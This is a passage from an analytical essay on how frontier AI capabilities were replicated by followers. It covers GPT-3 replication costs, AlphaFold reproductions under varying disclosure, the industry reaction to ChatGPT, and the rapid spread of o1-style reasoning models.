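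Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM, a free program for training large language models on many chips at once, which Nvidia had published in September 2019. In April 2021 its developers explained how to extend the approach to thousands of chips, which partly filled the gap OpenAI had left by keeping its software secret. Even so, Cottier thinks that OPT-175B would have been ready about two weeks sooner if GPT-3's training code had been public. He estimates that it would have saved EleutherAI, which had fewer and mostly part-time people, two months.

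The published method also saved followers some experiments. A developer has to choose settings such as how much the model's parameters change after each batch of text, and testing them uses compute. Cottier estimates that copying a complete set of settings saves 8 per cent of the total compute cost of a replication (range 1 to 20 per cent). EleutherAI took its settings from GPT-3 because it couldn't afford to search for its own, and Cottier guesses that this saved between two weeks and a month.

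### Trial and error

The second line of the table should be the most important one for judging the value of knowing that something works. A follower that knows the method works, and knows most of its details, should waste less on failed trials, so the total should fall faster than the cost of the final run. It seems to do so, but only slightly. The total was 4.1 times the cost of the final run for GPT-3 and 3.5 times for OPT-175B.

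But Cottier based both ratios on an assumption rather than on measurements. Drawing on his own intuition and one expert's opinion, he assumed that every project of this kind spends about three times the cost of its final run, with a range of two to five, and he applied that range to both models. The two ratios differ because the average of a wide, lopsided range lies well above its middle, and his range for GPT-3's final run was much wider. Treating all the ranges as log-normal, a standard shape for lopsided quantities, and multiplying their averages gives totals of about $50 million and $6 million, almost exactly his figures. The table therefore doesn't show whether Meta needed less trial and error than OpenAI.

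The 2024 study found some data on followers. OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. BLOOM's final run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, so the whole project used 2.7 times as much as the final run. EleutherAI used about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work, which puts the total at about 1.5 times the final run. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that such a low ratio was exceptional, because the group had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky".

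No comparable figure is publicly known for GPT-3, and only OpenAI could provide one. The smaller versions described in OpenAI's paper add 14 per cent to the compute, but the true figure is almost certainly higher, because the paper doesn't account for failures and other experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated that such projects use 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run in total, with a middle value of 2.2. If OpenAI's ratio was 2, Meta saved nothing on trial and error. If it was 4, OpenAI spent $3 on trial and error for every dollar of final training, and Meta cut that by about two thirds, to roughly $1.

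The overall fall in cost is also smaller by the later study's method, which counts only the value that a project's chips lose while the project is using them, instead of the price of renting them. By this method, GPT-3's entire development used about $4 million of hardware, and OPT-175B's final run used about $700,000 of hardware and energy. Multiplying the second figure by 2.2 to include trials gives about $1.5 million, so the total fell by a factor of 2.6 instead of 8. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three, but replication became cheaper by both methods.

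### Conviction without compute

Unlike Google, EleutherAI needed no persuading to replicate GPT-3, which was its founding goal, but it had no money for chips. It began with free use of Google's processors, which was not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a new cloud computing company, then offered it chips for free. In return, CoreWeave got its equipment tested and learned what customers would need to train large language models.

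EleutherAI's members assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, part of which Meta later used for OPT-175B. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its work, dates GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B to 2021. The group's largest model followed in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) write that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the largest model of its type that anyone could download at the time. It had less than an eighth of GPT-3's parameters and performed clearly worse than GPT-3.

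Sid Black, who did most of the work on it, told Cottier the team had a 40 to 50 per cent chance of having the skills to replicate GPT-3 and lacking only the compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident, since the team had never had the opportunity to run into the problems of a larger model, but he still put the chance above 20 per cent. Academic groups had similar difficulties. BigScience, an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face started, could train BLOOM because French research agencies gave it about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer.

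Money and experience can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with $2 million for compute, only three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could have paid for failed attempts and inefficient use of their chips. A follower with less money needs better information, as in the 20-approach example.

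EleutherAI turned out to be short of one particular piece of information. In March 2022, a month after it released GPT-NeoX-20B, researchers at DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that GPT-3 and most of its successors had too many parameters for the amount of text they had learned from. Their formula predicts a model's error, *L*, from its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens of text, *D*:

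*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25. The limited amount of text therefore added about four times as much to GPT-3's error as its limited size did. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same error with about a third of the compute.

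That is only 13 per cent more compute than EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B. If its members had known the right proportions a year earlier, they might have come close to matching GPT-3 with the chips they had been given. They would have needed several times as much text, and equal error by this formula doesn't guarantee equal ability on every task. But the comparison suggests that they lacked a better method as well as compute. GPT-3's success didn't show them one, and if anything it led them and everyone else in the wrong direction. Meta copied GPT-3's proportions because it wanted a replica, and by this calculation it used about three times as much compute for the final run as that level of performance required.

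Training GPT-3 took about 15 days on 10,000 chips. By one rough estimate, training a model of similar ability on the same number of newer chips would now take less than an hour.

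## AlphaFold: the same capability reproduced under three levels of disclosure

Anyone who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 had OpenAI's paper from the first day. DeepMind varied how much it disclosed about its protein models, so they allow a comparison that GPT-3 does not. For seven months after DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2, other scientists had only its test results and a short talk. DeepMind then published a paper, the code and the trained model. For AlphaFold 3, in 2024, it published a paper but at first held back the code. Outsiders built a similar system at each level of disclosure.

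### A blind test for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have tried for more than half a century to compute it from the sequence of amino acids. A competition called CASP tests their methods every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published and send out only the sequences. Participants usually have three weeks to return predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Ninety-seven research groups took part in the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

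The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein that a prediction gets right. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, by the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, explains that random predictions score about 20, those with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and those that are right in nearly every detail more than 90. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. Even on the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions scored below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

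DeepMind's CASP14 result gave outsiders better reason to believe it than most AI demonstrations have. The assessors knew DeepMind's entry only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Cheating would have been difficult because the answers were not public. Experimenters also used CASP14 predictions to help solve three difficult structures from their own X-ray data.

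AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. AlQuraishi calls a problem scientific when nobody knows how to reach the answer, and engineering when experts know what needs to be done and the question is whether they have the resources to do it. In AlQuraishi's view, AlphaFold 2 had settled the question of whether the problem could be solved at all, so most of the remaining work had become engineering. This is Wiener's argument again, although AlQuraishi was also relying on what DeepMind had revealed about the method.

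### RoseTTAFold: a result and a talk

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference in December 2020, in a talk of about 30 minutes. CASP expects speakers to describe their methods about as fully as a published paper would. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind fell short of this standard, and AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk".

David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come second. "It felt like I just lost my job," said Minkyung Baek, a researcher there, in Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. Baek and colleagues began building a similar system, RoseTTAFold. They had it running in a public blind test by 15 May 2021 and posted a preprint in June. Their paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's.

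Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas from the talk:

- Give the network the raw sequences of related proteins, instead of statistics that summarise them. (If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are often close together in the folded protein.)
- Use attention, a technique from language models that relates distant parts of a sequence.
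- Process the sequences and a map of the distances between amino acids on two parallel tracks that exchange information.
- Refine the positions of the atoms directly, with a type of network that handles rotated copies of a structure consistently.
- Train the whole system at once on the error in the final structure.

The group could not learn from the talk how to connect these parts, so it tried many arrangements. A two-track version did considerably better than the group's own CASP14 entry. Adding a third track, which works on three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two, improved the results again. As the researchers understood AlphaFold 2, it worked on three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished processing the sequences and distances.

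RoseTTAFold still fell short of AlphaFold 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 on the CASP14 proteins and Baker's original entry 0.74, according to *Protein Structure Prediction*, and RoseTTAFold came somewhere between them. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, says the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, a stronger claim than the paper makes. The CASP14 answers were also public by the time RoseTTAFold was tested on them, so its score didn't come from a blind test. Better evidence comes from the public test it entered in May, where it beat every other automatic service on 69 new proteins, though none of those services used AlphaFold 2.

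Baek and colleagues didn't have enough memory on their chips to train a larger network or to train on whole large proteins, so they trained on pieces of them. Combining predictions from several pieces was more accurate than predicting a whole protein at once. After an hour and a half of database searches, the finished program could predict the backbone of a protein of up to 400 amino acids in about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card.

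DeepMind had reported using several chips for hours or days on each prediction, which misleadingly suggested that the method needed that much computing. AlQuraishi could not see why it would, and Baek and colleagues listed heavier computing as one possible reason for AlphaFold 2's lead. Jumper and colleagues later found that one slow step, averaging over repeated runs, had made almost no difference to accuracy, and that leaving it out made the program eight times faster.

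GeekWire quotes Baker as saying of DeepMind, "Our work is really based on their advances." But some of the five ideas were already known. AlQuraishi had spent two years on networks that handle rotation, and had earlier built a system whose parts were all trained together. That system made little use of related sequences, which AlQuraishi now thought might have been a strategic mistake. For a specialist like this, the talk mostly showed which combination of familiar approaches to use, so it worked as a hint in the 20-approach example. We can't tell what Baker's group would have achieved with the scores alone.

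### OpenFold: a paper, code and a trained model

In its July 2021 paper, DeepMind disclosed much that is in neither Baek's list nor AlQuraishi's account of the talk. For example, DeepMind had used an early version of the model to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the most confident predictions and trained a new model on them together with experimental structures. Jumper and colleagues write that this considerably improved accuracy. DeepMind also released the trained model and the code for running it, but withheld the training code and some of the prepared data.

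A team that included AlQuraishi rebuilt the missing parts and trained its own copy, OpenFold. Because the design was identical, the team could load DeepMind's trained model into its own code and check that everything worked, as Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenFold*. On 90 protein segments from the 2022 round of CASP, OpenFold's average GDT score was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of them. (Both scores are lower than in 2020 because these were different proteins and the comparison used averages instead of medians.)

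Training took about seven weeks on 44 Nvidia A100s, or about 50,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $100,000, far less than Meta spent replicating GPT-3. DeepMind had trained each model for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips, or about 34,000 core-hours, but the chips are too different for a direct comparison.

The team describes OpenFold as trained from scratch, but its training examples included AlphaFold 2's predictions for about 270,000 sequences, a form of distillation. The team used these predictions because training its own model to generate them would have taken too much compute. They may not have mattered much. In a separate experiment, a version trained without them on only 10,000 experimental structures reached 0.81 on another accuracy scale, where the full model peaked at 0.83.

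The same experiments suggest that a follower who knew AlphaFold 2's published design could match the first AlphaFold with about a hundredth of the data. OpenFold scored 0.64 after training on just 1,000 experimental structures. The first AlphaFold, which won CASP in 2018, trained on more than 100,000 and had a median score of 0.62, although on different proteins.

OpenFold also reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 hours of chip time. A developer could therefore have tried more than 30 designs with the compute needed for one full training run. If RoseTTAFold's networks learned at a similar rate, this may help explain how a university group could test so many designs in a few months.

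### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published the paper in May 2024. At first, outsiders could use the model only through a website, with restrictions. The code came out in November, for academic use.

The start-up Chai Discovery had already released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 about a week after DeepMind released its code, too soon to have built it from that code. ByteDance developed another version, Protenix. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports that Boltz-1 reaches AlphaFold 3's level of accuracy. The MIT researchers released the trained model, the data and the training code, so the next follower had more to work with than they had.

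Outside judgements are a little more cautious. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* says that models that follow AlphaFold 3 "have come close to fully matching its performance". How close depends on the task. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested a newer system of its own on how antibodies attach to their targets, and reported 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. These figures imply that AlphaFold 3 made more than eight times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2. Isomorphic chose the test and had an interest in the result, but it had no obvious reason to make AlphaFold 3 look good.

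### What the extra disclosure bought

| What followers had | Follower | Lag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results and a talk | RoseTTAFold | About 6 months to the preprint | Between the old runner-up and AlphaFold 2 |
| Paper, running code and trained model | OpenFold | A year or a little more | Equal to AlphaFold 2 |
| Paper and limited use through a website | Chai-1 and Boltz-1 | 4 months and 6 months | Close to AlphaFold 3 on many tasks, but apparently not on antibodies |

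More disclosure brought followers closer to the leader's accuracy but did not make them faster. OpenFold's team had the most information and took the longest, probably because few people urgently needed a copy. Biologists who wanted predictions could run AlphaFold 2 itself, and only those who wanted to train new versions had a use for OpenFold. In early 2021, nobody outside DeepMind knew whether or when they could use AlphaFold 2, so Baker's group had a strong reason to build its own. Meta's late start on GPT-3 is a similar case.

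DeepMind did not release the code for the first AlphaFold, but according to AlQuraishi, its two talks at the 2018 conference gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away. It published the full method months later. By 2020 other groups had clearly surpassed the first AlphaFold, and public services roughly matched it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore suggest that the delay in disclosing AlphaFold 2 may not have been critical either. But they note that the first AlphaFold built directly on ideas from other CASP participants, while AlphaFold 2 relied much more on DeepMind's own ideas, which presumably made it harder to reconstruct.

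The best available guess at when the rest of the field would have reached this capability without AlphaFold 2 is AlQuraishi's old forecast of the late 2020s. OpenFold's training ended around 2022, so on that forecast DeepMind's disclosures saved academics roughly five years. The forecast came from one well-placed person who admitted to having misjudged the difficulty of the problem.

The three rounds differ in more than disclosure. The teams that followed AlphaFold 3 could draw on three years of work with AlphaFold 2's code and adapt OpenFold's training software, but they also had a harder problem to solve. Baker's group was already the strongest of DeepMind's competitors, so its six months are weak evidence of how long an average laboratory would have needed.

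Followers in this field also had advantages that most AI developers lack. Anyone could download the experimental structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from, which had taken biologists decades to produce. CASP and similar tests showed whether the leader had succeeded and gave followers a score for each new attempt. The leader could also get only so far ahead, so a follower that took two years could still catch up. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that predictions for single proteins improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and had almost stopped improving by 2024, because the best were already about as accurate as the experiments.

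### IsoDDE: results without a method

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced the newer system, IsoDDE, and kept it for itself and its partners. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a public test of how small molecules fit into proteins. Isomorphic published a 27-page report with many results and very little about the method. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to explain them.

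This is closer to announcing only that a capability exists than anything DeepMind disclosed about AlphaFold 2 or 3. The evidence is weaker than at CASP14, though, because Isomorphic ran the comparisons itself. AlQuraishi accepted the result and called it a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". No outside model had matched it when Scientific American's article appeared that month.

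Outsiders did not agree on where Isomorphic's advantage might have come from. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' private data, and that nobody outside knew how much this had helped. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because Corso's team was still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, a follower should spend its money on testing new designs. But if private data made the difference, those tests could all fail even though the capability is real.

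## ChatGPT: proof that people wanted the product

ChatGPT mostly showed other developers what people would use, whereas GPT-3 and AlphaFold had shown them what they could build. OpenAI had already published the method when it released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Google and Anthropic each had a comparable system that they had decided not to release.

### A method already in print

A model like GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a user who asks it a question may get a list of similar questions instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict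 which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model to earn higher scores from the second. Each step used about 33,000 requests or fewer. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT was fundamentally the same technology as the models the company already sold to programmers. The main novelty was a free web page where anyone could talk to such a model.

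Google had LaMDA, a conversational model that became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. Its sister company DeepMind had Sparrow, which, like ChatGPT, had learned from human feedback and could also look things up online (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 (Perrigo, *Inside Anthropic*), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held it back for safety testing. He has since said that he was worried about starting an arms race, NDTV reports.

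### Doubts about demand

Developers had little evidence before November 2022 that a chatbot would be popular. In August, Meta had opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on its GPT-3 replica, to the American public without much success. In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the demo within three days after critics pointed out its confident mistakes.

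OpenAI's staff were not impressed by ChatGPT either. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which Greg Brockman, the company's president, says "None of us were that enamored by it." OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on more specialised tools.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI changed its mind. According to Forbes, the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company, while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were taking off outside it. A Reuters report, carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, cites four people who said Altman heard rumours in mid-November about Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Both accounts may be true. If Reuters is right, the rumours helped to start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid by withholding its model.

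In the 20-approach example, every developer knew that success was worth $200 million. Suppose instead that a developer already has the right approach but expects to earn only $30 million from a product that would cost $40 million to build. It will not build the product. If it then learns that the product is worth $200 million, it will start at once, although it has learned nothing about the method. Google was in roughly this position.

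ChatGPT was free at first, so its popularity did not show how many people would pay for it. But people kept using it, and by July 2026 it had nearly a billion weekly users, according to The Information, although OpenAI had hoped to reach that number seven months earlier.

### Google's alarm

At a company meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that its reputation would suffer more if something went wrong. According to Entrepreneur, Dean said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" but was looking to put such models into real products.

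The caution did not last. By 22 December the New York Times had reported that Google regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine and that Pichai was reorganising teams to respond (relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot*, 2022). Google also asked its founders for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. According to The Decoder's summary of a later Bloomberg report, every major Google service with more than a billion users was to include generative AI within months.

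On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which Fortune (2023) describes as running on LaMDA. Google already had a suitable model, so the 68 days are how long it took to change its mind and prepare a product, not how long it needed to reproduce ChatGPT.

Dean's worry about Google's reputation proved reasonable. Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. On 2 March, employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demo. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

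In an interview with the podcast Hard Fork that March, Pichai said that OpenAI's technical progress had not surprised Google, but that the public's reception of ChatGPT had surprised many people there.

Google took much longer to catch up with OpenAI than to announce a rival product. In December 2025, three years after Google's alarm, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

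### Other developers

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, confirmed its plans for Ernie Bot the day after Google announced Bard. When Baidu presented the bot on 16 March, its chief executive, Robin Li, showed recorded examples instead of a live demonstration. Li admitted that the product was imperfect and said Baidu was launching it because of market demand. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so Chinese companies could see the demand without competing with ChatGPT at home.

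| Date in 2023 | Developer | What it did | What it had before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google | Announced Bard, which opened to the public on 21 March | LaMDA |
| 24 February | Meta | Released LLaMA, a new family of models, to researchers | OPT-175B and BlenderBot 3 |
| 14 March | Anthropic | Released Claude | An earlier version of Claude |
| 16 March | Baidu | Presented Ernie Bot, which opened to the public on 31 August | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
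| April | Alibaba | Announced the chatbot Tongyi Qianwen | M6, another large model |
| June | Baichuan | Released its first model | Nothing; founded in April 2023 |
| September | Mistral | Released its first model | Nothing; founded in April 2023 |

The established companies already had large models, so their release dates are weak evidence of how fast a newcomer could follow. Baichuan, which released a model two months after its founding, is a better test. But it used LLaMA's published design, so it had far more to work with than the news of ChatGPT's success.

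### Money

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the new investment, because the Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were already in advanced talks about funding.

Anthropic's largest early investor, the cryptocurrency firm FTX, invested $500 million before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Perrigo thinks withholding Claude in 2022 probably cost the company billions. Anthropic's investors were backing a working model as well as a proven market, so the increase in funding doesn't measure the effect of ChatGPT alone.

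The new companies show that effect more clearly, since they had no product when they raised money. In February 2023 Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, offered $50 million of his own money to build a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI. Wang Xiaochuan, who had founded the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in April, also with $50 million. In France, Mistral raised €105 million in June, weeks after it was founded.

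### Hiring

Mistral's investors were paying largely for its founders' experience. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had helped create LLaMA at Meta.

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT ends with a list of the people who worked on it, so recruiters knew whom to approach. Two of them, Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic, were on the xAI founding team that Elon Musk announced in July 2023. Another, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory in July 2025. By then Zhao had also worked on several later models, so Meta was hiring for more than experience with ChatGPT.

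Noam Shazeer helped build Google's early chatbot Meena and left in 2021, frustrated that the company would not release it. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology and bring him back, according to the Wall Street Journal.

### Imitations for a few hundred dollars

Within four months of ChatGPT's release, university researchers were cheaply making chatbots that seemed to match it. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for one of its models to generate 52,000 instructions and answers, then spent less than $100 training LLaMA on them for three hours. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

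Taori and colleagues thanked OpenAI for "showing what can be achieved". They also recognised that their own release would show both researchers and people with bad intentions what was feasible. They took the public demo down on 21 March, less than a week after its release, because of its cost and inadequate content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

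The Vicuna Team (2023) trained a larger LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training cost about $300. The team reported that Vicuna had more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had marked both chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. Such percentages understate the gap between models. By the same method, the untuned LLaMA scored 74 per cent of Vicuna's total, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers more than nine times out of ten.

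The prices also exclude the cost of training the underlying model. Meta used 135,000 chip-hours to train the version of LLaMA that Vicuna started from. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for OpenFold, that is $270,000, or 900 times the advertised cost of Vicuna.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such imitation passed on ability in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. The results impressed them at first, because human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

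The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time. The best-trained imitation did so 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked the same question again. Nearly all of the imitation's answers had an authoritative tone, including wrong ones.

Narrow imitation worked better than broad imitation. On a test of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. Training LLaMA on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test raised its score to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

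Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a follower whose underlying model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's style without paying people to write examples, but that a follower with a weaker model had to improve it first. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple methods. Followers can now start from much stronger free models, and distillation from later reasoning models has passed on problem-solving ability as well as style. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what distillation can do today.

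### What would have come anyway

Much of this wave was already under way when ChatGPT was released. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022, so investors had begun to take an interest in generative AI by then. Meta trained LLaMA between December 2022 and February 2023 and had probably planned most of the work earlier.

According to Reuters's sources, OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March. If OpenAI had waited until then to release a chatbot, the public would have got a better one three and a half months later than it got ChatGPT, and rivals would presumably have reacted in much the same way. The delay might have been longer, since OpenAI had already shelved its chatbot once.

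It is harder to say what Google would have done. ITPro notes that nobody outside Google knows whether Bard kept to its original timetable, and that other reports had pointed to a launch in May. Those reports may describe plans Google made after ChatGPT. Google had withheld LaMDA from general release since announcing it in 2021, and Dean was still defending that caution in December 2022. Without a rival's success, Google could have kept waiting for as long as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

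The new companies probably depended most on a visible success. Specialists could read in March 2022 how to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, but Wang Huiwen, who had made his fortune in food delivery, offered his $50 million only after millions of people had used ChatGPT.

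## OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed

OpenAI published a description of ChatGPT's method months before it released the chatbot. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it published only test results and some hints about the method. Within six months, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot AI and Anthropic had released models of the same kind.

A reasoning model such as o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It may check a step, find a mistake and try another approach. Older models would produce some reasoning if a user asked them to think step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason well. In this method, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely.

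The improvement was largest in mathematics. The AIME is a competition for strong American secondary-school students. Its answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with one attempt per problem, its standard model, GPT-4o, solved 9.3 per cent of the 2024 problems, o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released on 12 September, solved 44.6 per cent, and the unreleased o1 solved 74.4 per cent.

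### What OpenAI gave away

In its post, OpenAI named the type of method, "large-scale reinforcement learning", and called the training highly data-efficient. One graph showed o1's AIME score rising steadily as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and another showed it rising steadily as the trained model reasoned for longer. The post also included samples of the model's unedited reasoning on several problems.

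OpenAI did not disclose the training problems, the scoring method, the model's size or the amount of compute. People who used o1-preview saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it had to leave that reasoning unpolished, which made it unfit to show to users. But OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the raw reasoning, and a rival can't easily train a model on hidden reasoning.

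Followers therefore knew much more than that the capability was achievable. They knew that it came from reinforcement learning, not from a bigger pretraining run or a cleverer prompt. The first graph also showed them that further training would keep improving performance, which matters to a developer whose first small experiments gave disappointing results.

The hints left one large question open. A program that plays chess or Go usually relies on tree search, which means exploring several continuations, scoring them and following up the most promising. OpenAI might have built something similar for mathematics. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of o1's developers, introduces the model as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used tree search,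 so a listener could easily have taken this as a reason to try it. *o1 a technical primer* drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's wording. It argues that o1 used no separate search program and had simply learned to explore alternatives within its chain of reasoning. (Rumours about an OpenAI project called Q* had encouraged guesses of both kinds since late 2023.)

### The followers

| Date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024, single attempt (%) | Weeks after o1-preview |
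|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6 | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 52.5 | 10 |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0 | 11 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, December version | OpenAI | 79.2 | 14 |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 60.0 | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8 | 19 |
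| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 77.5 | 19 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | Anthropic | 61.3 | 24 |

The developers reported most of these scores themselves. Google had published none for its model, so Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues entered the problems into the model's web page by hand for *s1* (2025).

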